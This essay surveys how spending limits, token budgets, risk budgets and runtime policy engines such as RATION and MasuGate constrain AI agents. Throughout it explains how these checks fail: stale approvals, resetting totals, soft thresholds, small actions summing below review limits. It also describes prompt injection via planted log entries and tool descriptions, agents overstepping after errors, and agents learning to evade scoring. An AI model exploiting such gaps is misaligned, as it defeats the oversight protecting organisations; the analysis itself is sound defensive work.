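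Software can check a large log by dividing it into parts and checking each part separately. MonPoly's developers did this with more than 26 billion events from Google, covering two years. For a per-user limit, this works only if all of a user's withdrawals are in the same part.

The monitor itself may contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues present a monitor for an extended version of the logic that includes sums. They proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. When they compared its results with MonPoly's, they found previously unknown bugs in MonPoly.

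Their theorem guarantees that every match the monitor reports satisfies the formula on the events it received, and that the monitor eventually reports every match those events establish. To find violations, users give the monitor the negation of their rule. The monitor may have to wait for later events when a rule concerns the future, such as one requiring a manager to approve a report within six days, but a 30-day sum depends only on past events.

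The theorem does not guarantee that the formula expresses what its author meant. A monitor proved to follow its formula would still miss the five withdrawals of $9,000 if it ran the first version of the withdrawal rule.

### Two requests at once

A monitor can find a violation in a log, but to prevent one the system has to check the total before it makes each payment. This check can fail when several agents share a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9 when two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit.

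| Order of events | Total spent |
|---|---|
| The system checks agent A's request against 9 credits and approves it | 9 |
| The system checks agent B's request against 9 credits and approves it | 9 |
| A's transfer goes through | 10 |
| B's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both approvals were correct when the system gave them, but B's was out of date by the time the transfer went through. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization. The two transfers come from different accounts, so a database that only stops two programs from changing the same account at once would not prevent it.

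The overspending grows with the number of agents. Suppose the total so far is S, the limit is L and m agents each request an amount a. If S + a ≤ L and the system checks all m requests before making any payment, the total can reach

S + ma.

If 9 credits of a 10-credit limit are already spent and 100 agents each request 1 more, approving every request brings the total to 109. None of the agents has to be dishonest or know about the others.

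The simplest remedy is a lock, which lets only one request at a time go from check to payment. Agent B's request would wait until A's transfer was complete, and the system would then check it against a total of 10 and refuse it. A single lock for the whole system makes unrelated payments wait too, so a separate lock for each budget is usually better.

The system can also recheck the total immediately before it pays. The recheck and the payment must form one indivisible step, or another payment could come between them.

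A third method is to reserve the money when the system approves the request. Once the system approves A's request, the team has 9 credits spent and 1 reserved, so none are left for B. If A's transfer fails, the system releases the reserved credit. The check and the reservation have to be one indivisible step.

Releasing a reservation too early can let spending exceed the limit. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that turns a reservation into a permanent charge as soon as it gives the agent a signed payment. The system does not release the money if the payment does not appear, because the agent could still submit it later.

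A similar problem arises when a program crashes after sending a payment but before receiving an answer, because it cannot determine whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) records the intended action before sending it and marks the outcome as unknown after a crash. It does not resend the action automatically, since that could pay the same bill twice. The safe course is to keep the money reserved in the budget until someone finds out what happened.

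### Approvals that wait for a person

Some requests need a manager's approval, which may take hours. If the system holds a single lock on all payments while it waits, no other payment can go through. If it releases the lock and rechecks the total after the approval, another agent may have spent the money by then, and the system would have to refuse a request the manager has just approved.

Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate, which sits between the agents and the database, and used it to compare these methods. In the test, one transfer waited for a simulated approval while 17 others arrived, 16 of them unrelated and one competing for the same budget.

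| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Approved transfer went through |
|---|---|---|
| One lock for everything | 0 of 16 | Yes |
| Recheck after approval | 16 of 16 | No |
| Lock on the affected budget only | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Reservation | 16 of 16 | Yes |

With a lock on the budget, the competing request waited about a second for the approval before the system refused it, whereas with a reservation the system refused it immediately, so the agent could look for another way to pay.

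In a larger test with up to 64 teams, budget locks and reservations again preserved every approval, while rechecking lost all of them. But the prototype became slow. With 64 teams, only 12.4 percent of the unrelated transfers went through during the one-second wait under reservations, and 7.5 percent under budget locks. Peng and Wu attribute this to queues and database overhead in the prototype.

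Reservations also tie up money that may never be spent. While a manager takes a week to consider a $9,000 request under a $10,000 monthly limit, the team has at most $1,000 available, even if the manager eventually rejects the request. A faulty agent that kept submitting requests could reserve the whole limit and block everyone else who shares it. Reservations should therefore expire, and the system should limit how much one agent can reserve.

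### How the methods performed under load

In Peng and Wu's main test of simultaneous payments, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A plain check followed by a payment let through 79.4 on average. Cedar, a language for writing authorization rules, averaged 80.8 when the calling program supplied the total. Cedar applied the rule correctly, but the total it received was out of date. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did a single lock and a hand-written database transaction.

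MasuGate is faster than the single lock when each transfer takes some time. Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers on 16 budgets. When each transfer needed 10 milliseconds of work between check and payment, MasuGate handled 86.4 transfers a second and the single lock handled 52.7. Without that delay, MasuGate was about 13 percent slower.

The hand-written transaction was about as fast as MasuGate, but a programmer has to build the spending rule into the payment code, whereas MasuGate keeps them separate. Changing the window from 24 hours to seven days meant editing four lines in both versions, but with MasuGate those lines were all in the rule, while in the hand-written version they were in the payment code.

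Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases by agents, using fixed scripts instead of AI models. On average, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases per run, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent, another tool for controlling agents, completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid.

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its built-in cost guard checks and charges in one step. But it overspent a team budget and oversold an item, because it checked both before a delay and not again afterward. Peng and Wu designed the test so that many purchases competed for nearly exhausted budgets, so errors would probably be rarer in ordinary use. However, an agent system running many copies at once could easily create similar conditions when a budget is about to run out.

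### Costs known only afterwards

Someone who makes a payment knows the amount in advance, but many of an AI agent's costs depend on use. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and nobody knows how many tokens a model's answer will take until it is finished. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that a program that counts tokens after each call can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it.

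The possible excess is easy to calculate. Suppose the program starts a call only while the recorded cost is below the budget B, and no call can cost more than m. With one call at a time, the final cost stays below B + m. If up to k calls can run at once, it stays below

B + km.

For a budget of $5, a maximum of $0.50 per call and 20 agents sharing the budget, the final cost could be almost $15.

Even a late count is much better than none. Ye and Tan cite a case from late 2025 in which two agents, in a system with no budget limit, got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026. Khan chose the software projects partly because users had reported such problems, so the collection shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

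Khan's program reserves the most a call could cost before it starts and refunds any unused amount afterwards. It refuses any call whose maximum cost would exceed the remaining budget, so the total stays within B. In a test with an agent that kept retrying a task under a cap of $0.02, five other methods each exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and Khan's program never did.

A four-line counter that used the same estimates also stayed within its cap with a single agent, so most of the benefit comes from reserving in advance. The rest of Khan's program guards against programming mistakes when several agents share a budget. In a test of that situation, a shared counter overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and never with one. Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice.

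Reserving the maximum leaves part of the budget unused. Khan's standard estimates were typically four to six times the actual cost. If a call costs $0.20 but the program must reserve $1, it will not start a call when $0.90 is left, although that would cover four calls. Khan could bring the estimates close to the actual cost by having the provider count the input tokens first, but this added about one to two seconds per call.

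The method also needs a reliable maximum. Some models do hidden reasoning that the provider charges for but the usual limit on answer length does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

Agents that can create helpers need one more rule, since each helper would otherwise bring a fresh budget. Ye and Tan require the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's:

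b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

They call this a conservation law and report no violations in 50 trials. But the trials tested the budgets that the parent handed out. A helper can still spend more than its share, as the agent that used 56,000 tokens did. A parent should therefore keep a reserve, and Ye and Tan suggest 10 to 15 percent. That would not always be enough, since this agent overspent by 16,000 tokens, or 16 percent of the group's 100,000-token budget. Wang's payment system also reduces the parent's budget by whatever a helper spends.

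### What a proof covers

Peng and Wu prove that, under certain conditions, MasuGate's decisions are the same as if the requests had arrived one at a time and the system had judged each against the total immediately before it. So if the total S starts at or below the limit L, and the system allows a payment of a only when S + a ≤ L, every payment leaves the total at or below L.

Such a proof covers the counter and the check that every payment must pass. It assumes that the records are complete, the amounts are correct, and the system has attributed each payment to the right person or agent.

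The records are complete only if every payment goes through the gate. Peng and Wu's guarantee does not apply if an administrator changes the database directly or an agent has another tool that spends from the same budget. Wang warns that an agent that can reach the signing function directly can bypass the policy check. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the general point that a safeguard can stop only events that the system controls, and that its decisions can depend only on information it observes. Even a formally verified monitor would have missed the unreported deposits at Commonwealth Bank if it had taken its data from the same faulty search.

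Wrong identities do similar damage, since the system will keep a separate and accurate total for each false name.

Amounts can be wrong for several reasons. An agent might understate a payment, so Wang's system reads the amount from the payment rather than from the agent's description. But the system sets a separate limit for each currency and does not convert between them, so an agent allowed the equivalent of $500 a day in each of three currencies can spend the equivalent of $1,500 a day. Khan's program relies on the costs that AI providers report, and Khan cites several cases where those reports left out some usage. Kurady and colleagues mention that software reading insurance documents may count the same loss twice if it appears under two claim numbers.

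A counter also needs a number for every action. Payments and tokens already have one, but someone would have to assign a number to harms without a price, such as the release of private data.

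## AI agents and large effects built from small actions

An AI agent can send messages, query databases and change files all day, far faster than anyone can review the results. A common answer is to let the agent do routine work alone but require a person's approval before consequential actions, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes. For example, a $50,000 transfer would wait for approval while a $40 one would go through. This approval rule is also a threshold, and it can fail in the same way as thresholds in banking and purchasing, even if the agent is not trying to avoid it.

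### The argument against checking only high-stakes actions

The argument has four premises:

1. Strict checks are expensive, so a company runs them only on actions it classes as high-stakes.
2. The company classes each action by looking at that action alone.
3. Many low-stakes actions can together have the same effect as a high-stakes one.
4. An agent, or many copies of it, can take those actions in the course of ordinary work.

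If all four are true, an agent can cause a large effect without ever triggering a strict check.

A reviewer who needs two minutes per action can check 240 actions in an eight-hour day. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day, so the reviewer can check fewer than 3 percent of them.

Some large effects can build up from small actions. Suppose an agent gives employees access to folders whenever they ask. No single grant matters much, but after 2,000 of them most of the staff may be able to read the payroll files. By contrast, a trade secret is disclosed as soon as an agent posts it on a public website, and a strict check on that one action would be enough to protect it.

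Ordinary work often comes in small pieces because many software tools handle one file, record or message at a time. An agent using these tools isn't splitting the work to evade a limit, so a ban on deliberate splitting, like the one on structuring, would not help. Extra steps also take an agent almost no effort, and many copies of an agent can reach a large total quickly. If 500 copies of a customer-service agent each give 50 customers a $20 credit, every copy stays within a $1,000 allowance, but the company loses $500,000.

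People can also misuse agents by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026).

The second premise is the easiest to change, because a company can judge each action together with the ones before it. Most of the remedies below do this in some form.

### A large bill and some unwanted searches

One real case is the $47,000 bill that two agents ran up by asking each other for clarification. Neither was trying to overspend.

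*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents went too far after harmless errors. The web tasks came from an existing test called Agent Meltdowns. In 12 tasks the page the user had asked for was missing, and in 18 the website refused requests because it had received too many. Without added protection, the agent behaved unsafely in 10 of the 12 tasks with missing pages and two of the other 18. It usually kept looking for another way to finish the job and probed web addresses the user had not mentioned.

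Du and colleagues argue that each attempt to recover could look reasonable by itself while the whole series went too far. But they counted a run as unsafe if it contained even one successful action that an AI judge rated medium or high in severity, so a good check on single actions might have caught some of these runs. The experiment supports the claim that agents can overstep without bad intent more strongly than the claim that only a running total can stop them.

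Du and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that does harm only through repetition. An attacker plants a false entry in a log that an agent reads, and the entry leads the agent to restart a service it is authorized to restart. One restart is harmless, but repeated restarts keep the service offline.

A large bill and some unwanted web searches are minor compared with the harms that strict checks are usually meant to prevent. These examples make the fourth premise credible, but they don't show how often small actions lead to serious damage.

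### Limits on agents that make payments

Companies that let agents spend money already limit totals as well as single payments. In June 2026, Visa said it had connected its network to ChatGPT so the chatbot can buy things from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa cards. The safeguards include spending limits, required approval steps and lists of approved merchants (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Visa's developer page, *Intelligent Commerce*, also offers tools for recording a customer's consent and setting spending limits.

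In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a system developed with Google that keeps a cryptographic record of what the customer authorized (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Customers can include limits on the payees, the size of payments, the total budget and how often payments recur, according to a draft posted with the IETF, an internet standards body. Merchants can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

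*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes in more detail how such limits work in AP2, a payment standard that Google announced in 2025. A customer might tell an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale and to spend no more than $1,000. The customer signs a mandate, a digital permission containing these conditions, and the agent can then buy the tickets without the customer present. A mandate can set a range for each payment and a total budget for repeated payments. It can also limit how often the agent pays, for example to once a month and at most 12 times. A merchant who is unsure whether an order matches the customer's wishes can require the customer to confirm it.

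Someone has to keep a record of earlier payments to enforce a limit on repeated ones. AP2 forbids agents to reuse a mandate unless the previous purchase attempt failed, which should prevent duplicate orders. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the company that releases the payment should not rely on the agent to obey this rule.

Developers can still limit the wrong total. According to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026), an agent that buys online services through a system run by the payment company Stripe can by default spend up to $100 a month with each provider. An agent that uses 15 providers can therefore spend $1,500 a month without exceeding the limit.

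Changing a limit can also reset the total by accident. Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, a guide to software for controlling agents' payments, explains that customers used to change a limit by canceling the mandate and creating a new one, which gave the agent a full new budget. If an agent had spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000, a replacement with the same limit would have let it spend 19,000 in all. Dakota now lets customers amend a mandate while keeping the running total.

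A spending alert gives weaker protection than a spending limit. Cloudflare's *Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts* describes an email triggered when a customer's usage charges reach $10. The email doesn't stop any spending, and it arrives the day after the account passes the threshold, by which time an agent working at full speed could have spent far more.

People may stop approving each purchase once they are used to an agent. Visa expects people to approve most purchases themselves at first. But Jack Forestell, its chief product officer, imagined an agent asking a customer who has done this a thousand times, "Do you want me to just not check?" If the customer says yes, the main remaining protections are spending limits, merchant lists and the bank's own fraud checks.

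### Effects without a price

Even spending is hard to total across currencies. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, gives developers a tool for capping an agent's total spending over a rolling period, but each cap covers only one currency. The tool counts each currency in its smallest unit, and these units differ in value, so the amounts "cannot be summed." A developer could convert currencies using exchange rates, but there is no published rate for comparing actions such as reading a medical record and sending an email.

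A company can still limit such actions separately, if it chooses suitable units.

| What the agent does | Obvious unit | Problem | Better unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads customer records | Queries | One query can return 50,000 records | Customers whose records it has read |
| Grants permissions | Grants | One administrator role can open every file | Files that more people can now open |
| Sends messages | Messages | One message can go to a list of 5,000 people | Recipients |

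The unit of the limit also affects how an agent works. If the company allows 100 queries a day, an agent that needs a lot of data has a reason to make each query as large as possible. A limit on the number of different customers avoids this and doesn't penalize an agent for looking up the same customer ten times. But whoever enforces the limit must be able to see how many customers each query covers. Du and colleagues note that this kind of control works less well when an agent has a general tool that accepts any command, because it may be hard to tell from the request what effect it will have.

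Separate limits leave a gap, because an agent can use 90 percent of each one without reaching any of them. The company could instead convert everything to points, such as one per customer record and 50 per permission, and cap the total. It would then have to justify these numbers, because if it set the points for permissions too low, an agent could do a great deal of damage with them while staying well within the cap.

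### When adding up gives the wrong answer

Even with good units, a running total can be far too low when two actions do more harm together than separately. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action is usually harmless, but together they may leak confidential data. Suppose the company gives each action one point and sets a limit of ten. The agent reaches only two points, although a leak might deserve 100. Lowering the limit to one would prevent the leak but also make the agent useless. The company needs a separate rule, such as requiring approval for external emails after the agent has read confidential data.

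In other cases, nearly all the harm comes from one small step. If a company has ten copies of its only backup and an agent deletes them one by one, the company loses the backup only at the tenth deletion. A limit of five deletions a day would only delay the loss until the second day. A better safeguard would be to count the remaining copies and run a strict check before the agent deletes any of the last two or three.

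A running total can also be too high. If an agent emails the same document to the same person three times, the second and third emails reveal nothing new. Counting them wastes part of the allowance but is otherwise safe.

### How small risks add up

Small actions can also add up to a large chance of a single accident. Suppose each action has a probability of at most p of causing a serious failure. After n actions, the probability of at least one failure is at most

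np.

The probability that at least one of several failures happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are related.

If the failures are independent and each has probability exactly p, the chance of getting through all n actions safely is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 actions on average, the results are as follows.

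| Actions | Upper limit np | Chance of at least one failure, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | None below 100% | 99.995% |

If a company applies strict checks only to actions with more than a 0.1 percent chance of failure, none of these actions is strictly checked. Yet after 10,000 of them, at least one failure is more likely than not.

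Copies of the same AI model may well make the same mistakes, so their failures are not independent. In the extreme case, there is a 0.01 percent chance that all 10,000 actions fail together, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is one, the same as if the actions failed independently. Failures that happen together are more dangerous for a company that could survive one accident but not thousands.

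To guarantee that the total risk over 10,000 actions stays below 1 percent, whether or not the failures are related, each action must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A company would need about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk per action is this low.

### Risk budgets

Since small risks add up, a company could set a budget for the total risk and subtract each action's risk from it. Differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about people while revealing little about any one of them, does this with mathematical guarantees.

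Suppose an analyst asks for the total salary of a ten-person team and then for the total without one member, Maria. Neither total reveals anyone's salary on its own, but if the answers are $712,000 and $640,000, the analyst can subtract to find that Maria earns $72,000.

Under differential privacy, the computer adds random noise to every answer. The noise must be large enough that any answer is about equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data. More precisely, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. For ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105.

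When the analyst gets a second answer with fresh noise, the factors multiply, so the losses add up:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. If the budget is 1, the computer must then stop answering. The guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also covers combinations such as the two salary totals, because the definition of the loss accounts for anything the analyst might work out from the answers.

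Most actions by AI agents have no comparable guarantee. Nobody can prove, for example, that sending an email uses up at most 0.01 of a company's tolerance for harm, so a budget for such actions has to rely on estimates.

Security researchers proposed budgets of this kind long before AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested that decisions about access to information should explicitly consider how much risk is acceptable. One way to do this is for an organization to decide how much risk it will accept in a month and issue a matching number of risk tokens. Riskier access uses more tokens. For example, a department with 1,000 tokens could read 1,000 ordinary files at one token each, or 20 sensitive files at 50 tokens each.

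Tokens cap the estimated total and make people choose which access they need. But if someone assigns tokens to each file separately, the total, like any other sum, can miss what the files reveal together. Two salary totals at one token each would use two tokens, although together they reveal Maria's pay. According to Du and colleagues, organizations have rarely adopted such schemes, perhaps because simpler access rules worked well enough for people. They think agents change this, since agents work much faster than people and do not fear punishment.

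### RATION

In October 2026 Du and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity published RATION, a working system based on this idea. They built it mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. RATION sets limits for each task and keeps running totals while the agent works.

Before the task begins, an AI model extracts any explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also assigns the task to a category, such as making payments or managing files. For each category, RATION has a list of tools that agents used in past tasks, along with thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact other people, and the number of tokens of text. Each threshold is normally set so that 95 percent of past tasks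 stayed at or below it.

A simple program then checks every call before it goes through. The program blocks any call that would break one of the user's limits or use a tool that is not on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the program only holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It also raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value to avoid interrupting the agent constantly.

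The soft thresholds therefore put no ceiling on the total. Suppose the threshold is 20 tool calls. After one intervention it is 30, after two it is 45, and after ten it is

20 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 1,153,

or about 58 times the original. An agent that carries on every time needs to reconsider only ten times to make more than 1,000 calls. By contrast, if the user allowed three emails, RATION blocks the fourth however often the agent tries to send it.

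Du and colleagues tested the system on four collections of tasks that included attacks.

| Test | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

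Switching on the parts of RATION one at a time showed which ones mattered. On AgentDyn, the user's limits on single actions reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7 to 22.4 percent. Adding the user's limits on totals reduced it to 9.1 percent, the list of tools to 5.9 percent, and the soft thresholds to 1.4 percent. On the telecom tasks in DTap, the soft thresholds made no difference. Hard limits on totals helped in both tests, but much less on the telecom tasks, where they reduced successful attacks from 17.2 to 14.7 percent.

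On the telecom tasks, attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded 15.7 percent of the time with their best method, compared with 6.4 percent for the standard attacks. Every successful attack that the researchers developed through repeated trials altered the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers protected these descriptions, the success rate fell to 1.2 percent.

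These tests mostly cover hijacked agents rather than ordinary work whose effects add up. The tasks with harmless web errors are more relevant here, and none of the 30 runs with RATION was unsafe. That is encouraging, but with only 30 runs, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as about 10 percent.

RATION also counts only within a single task. If an agent receives 100 requests in a day, its total resets to zero for each one, so it could give away access to the payroll files through 100 small tasks without passing any threshold. To prevent that, a company would need another total that covers all of its agents over the whole day.

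### Policies on Paths

A March 2026 paper by Kaptein and colleagues, subtitled "Policies on Paths," covers a whole organization instead of one task. It presents a theory with no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which sells software of this kind.

In their design, a central program called a policy engine examines each action before the agent takes it and estimates the probability that the action would break each company rule. The estimate takes into account what the agent has already done in the task and what other agents have done, so the engine can enforce rules about combinations of actions. For example, a bank may need to keep its advisers' information about a pending deal away from its traders. If an adviser's agent has read about the deal, the policy engine can stop it from working with a trader's agent.

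If the rules give an action probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the policy engine combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₘ).

For two rules with violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is the chance of breaking at least one rule if the violations are independent. Many small probabilities can combine into a large one, so twenty rules at 0.05 each give v = 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a long list of rules could block actions that no single rule would.

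The formula combines several rules for one action, but not the risks of many actions, so it does not by itself solve the problem of 10,000 actions with a small risk each. For that, Kaptein and colleagues propose a risk budget B for the whole organization. They add up the values of v at the last step of every task and require the expected total to be no more than B. A budget of 0.1 would allow an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment.

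Counting only the risk of a task's last step can miss risks from earlier steps. In one of the paper's example rules, the risk of a data leak is zero unless the current action sends data outside the company. If an agent emails confidential data to an outsider and then saves a file, this rule counts nothing against the budget. Adding up the risks of all the steps would avoid this but could count the same concern many times. It might be better to record the highest risk in each task, or to count risk against the budget whenever the agent takes a risky action.

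The budget is also of little use unless the probabilities are accurate. If they are, about one in ten actions with a score of 0.1 will break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's current scores only indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody yet has enough labeled records to test whether they are accurate probabilities. They call this the central open problem.

Kaptein and colleagues' approach also assumes that agents do not plan around the rules. They considered this assumption reasonable for agents at the time, but fragile. An agent that remembered past tasks and could see its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low, much as buyers learn to keep contracts below a threshold.

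The two approaches would work well together. RATION can stop a fourth email without estimating probabilities, but it has no rule for two permitted actions that are dangerous only in combination. A policy engine can enforce such a rule if someone has thought of it in advance. Kaptein and colleagues also allow a simple cap on the number of steps, which would work even if nobody had foreseen the danger.

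### Do tight budgets make agents useless?

An obvious objection to these limits is that agents are valuable because they can do a lot without supervision. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, so a limit that suits one task may be far too strict for another. They also point out that a company could eliminate violations by blocking every action, but then its agents would do no work.

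Strict controls can sharply reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Du and colleagues tested an existing defense that limits which tools an agent can use. On DTap, it cut the attack success rate to 11.2 percent, lower than RATION did. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 29 percent of its tasks, compared with 80.7 percent without any defense and 80.4 percent with RATION.

RATION does little to reduce agents' usefulness, partly because its thresholds are soft. About one ordinary task in 20 should exceed a threshold at the 95th percentile, and with three thresholds, up to 15 percent of ordinary tasks could exceed at least one. Hard limits would stop all of those tasks, but soft ones let the agent continue. When Du and colleagues set the thresholds at the 80th percentile, agents completed about as many tasks as before. That is good for usefulness, but it also suggests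 that the thresholds do not restrain agents much.

A budget can also make an agent more useful. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper argues that spending caps give agents more freedom, because an owner worries less about an agent that controls $10 than about one that controls $1,000. An agent with $10 could try many online services that cost a few cents each without asking permission every time. Papper is promoting a product, but the reasoning is sound when a task needs only small amounts. It is less convincing for an agent whose job requires reading a million records.

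How much a budget reduces an agent's usefulness depends largely on what happens when the budget runs out. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may do more harm than one that finishes. With Cloudflare's planned wallets, a user whose agent has reached its limit could ask an authorized person for more money.

### Strict checks when the budget runs low

A company can give an AI agent an allowance and subtract the size of each action from it. When too little is left for the next action, a person or a more thorough program reviews the work. If everything is in order, the reviewer refills the allowance and the agent continues.

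Suppose an agent reads 45,000 customer records, 50 at a time. If the company checks only queries for more than 100 records, it never checks this agent. If the company instead allows at most 5,000 records between checks, it checks the agent before the 101st query and every 100 queries after that, eight times in all. It would also run eight checks if the agent read the records one at a time. Apart from rounding, the number of checks depends on the total number of records read, not on the size of each query.

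This also takes much less work than checking every query. Reviewing all 900 at two minutes each would take 30 hours, while eight careful 20-minute reviews would take less than three. The company can choose a smaller allowance if it wants less to happen between reviews, but halving the allowance roughly doubles the number of reviews.

As with a payment over a limit, the reviewer has to look at everything since the last check and be willing to say no. If reviewers refill the allowance automatically, it becomes another soft threshold. Kaptein and colleagues warn that someone facing a mass of information under time pressure may approve it without real scrutiny, and it is easier to take eight reviews seriously than 900.

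The company still needs strict checks on single actions that could do great harm, such as publishing a secret or deleting the last backup. It also needs rules for combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider, since an agent could do both long before its allowance runs low.
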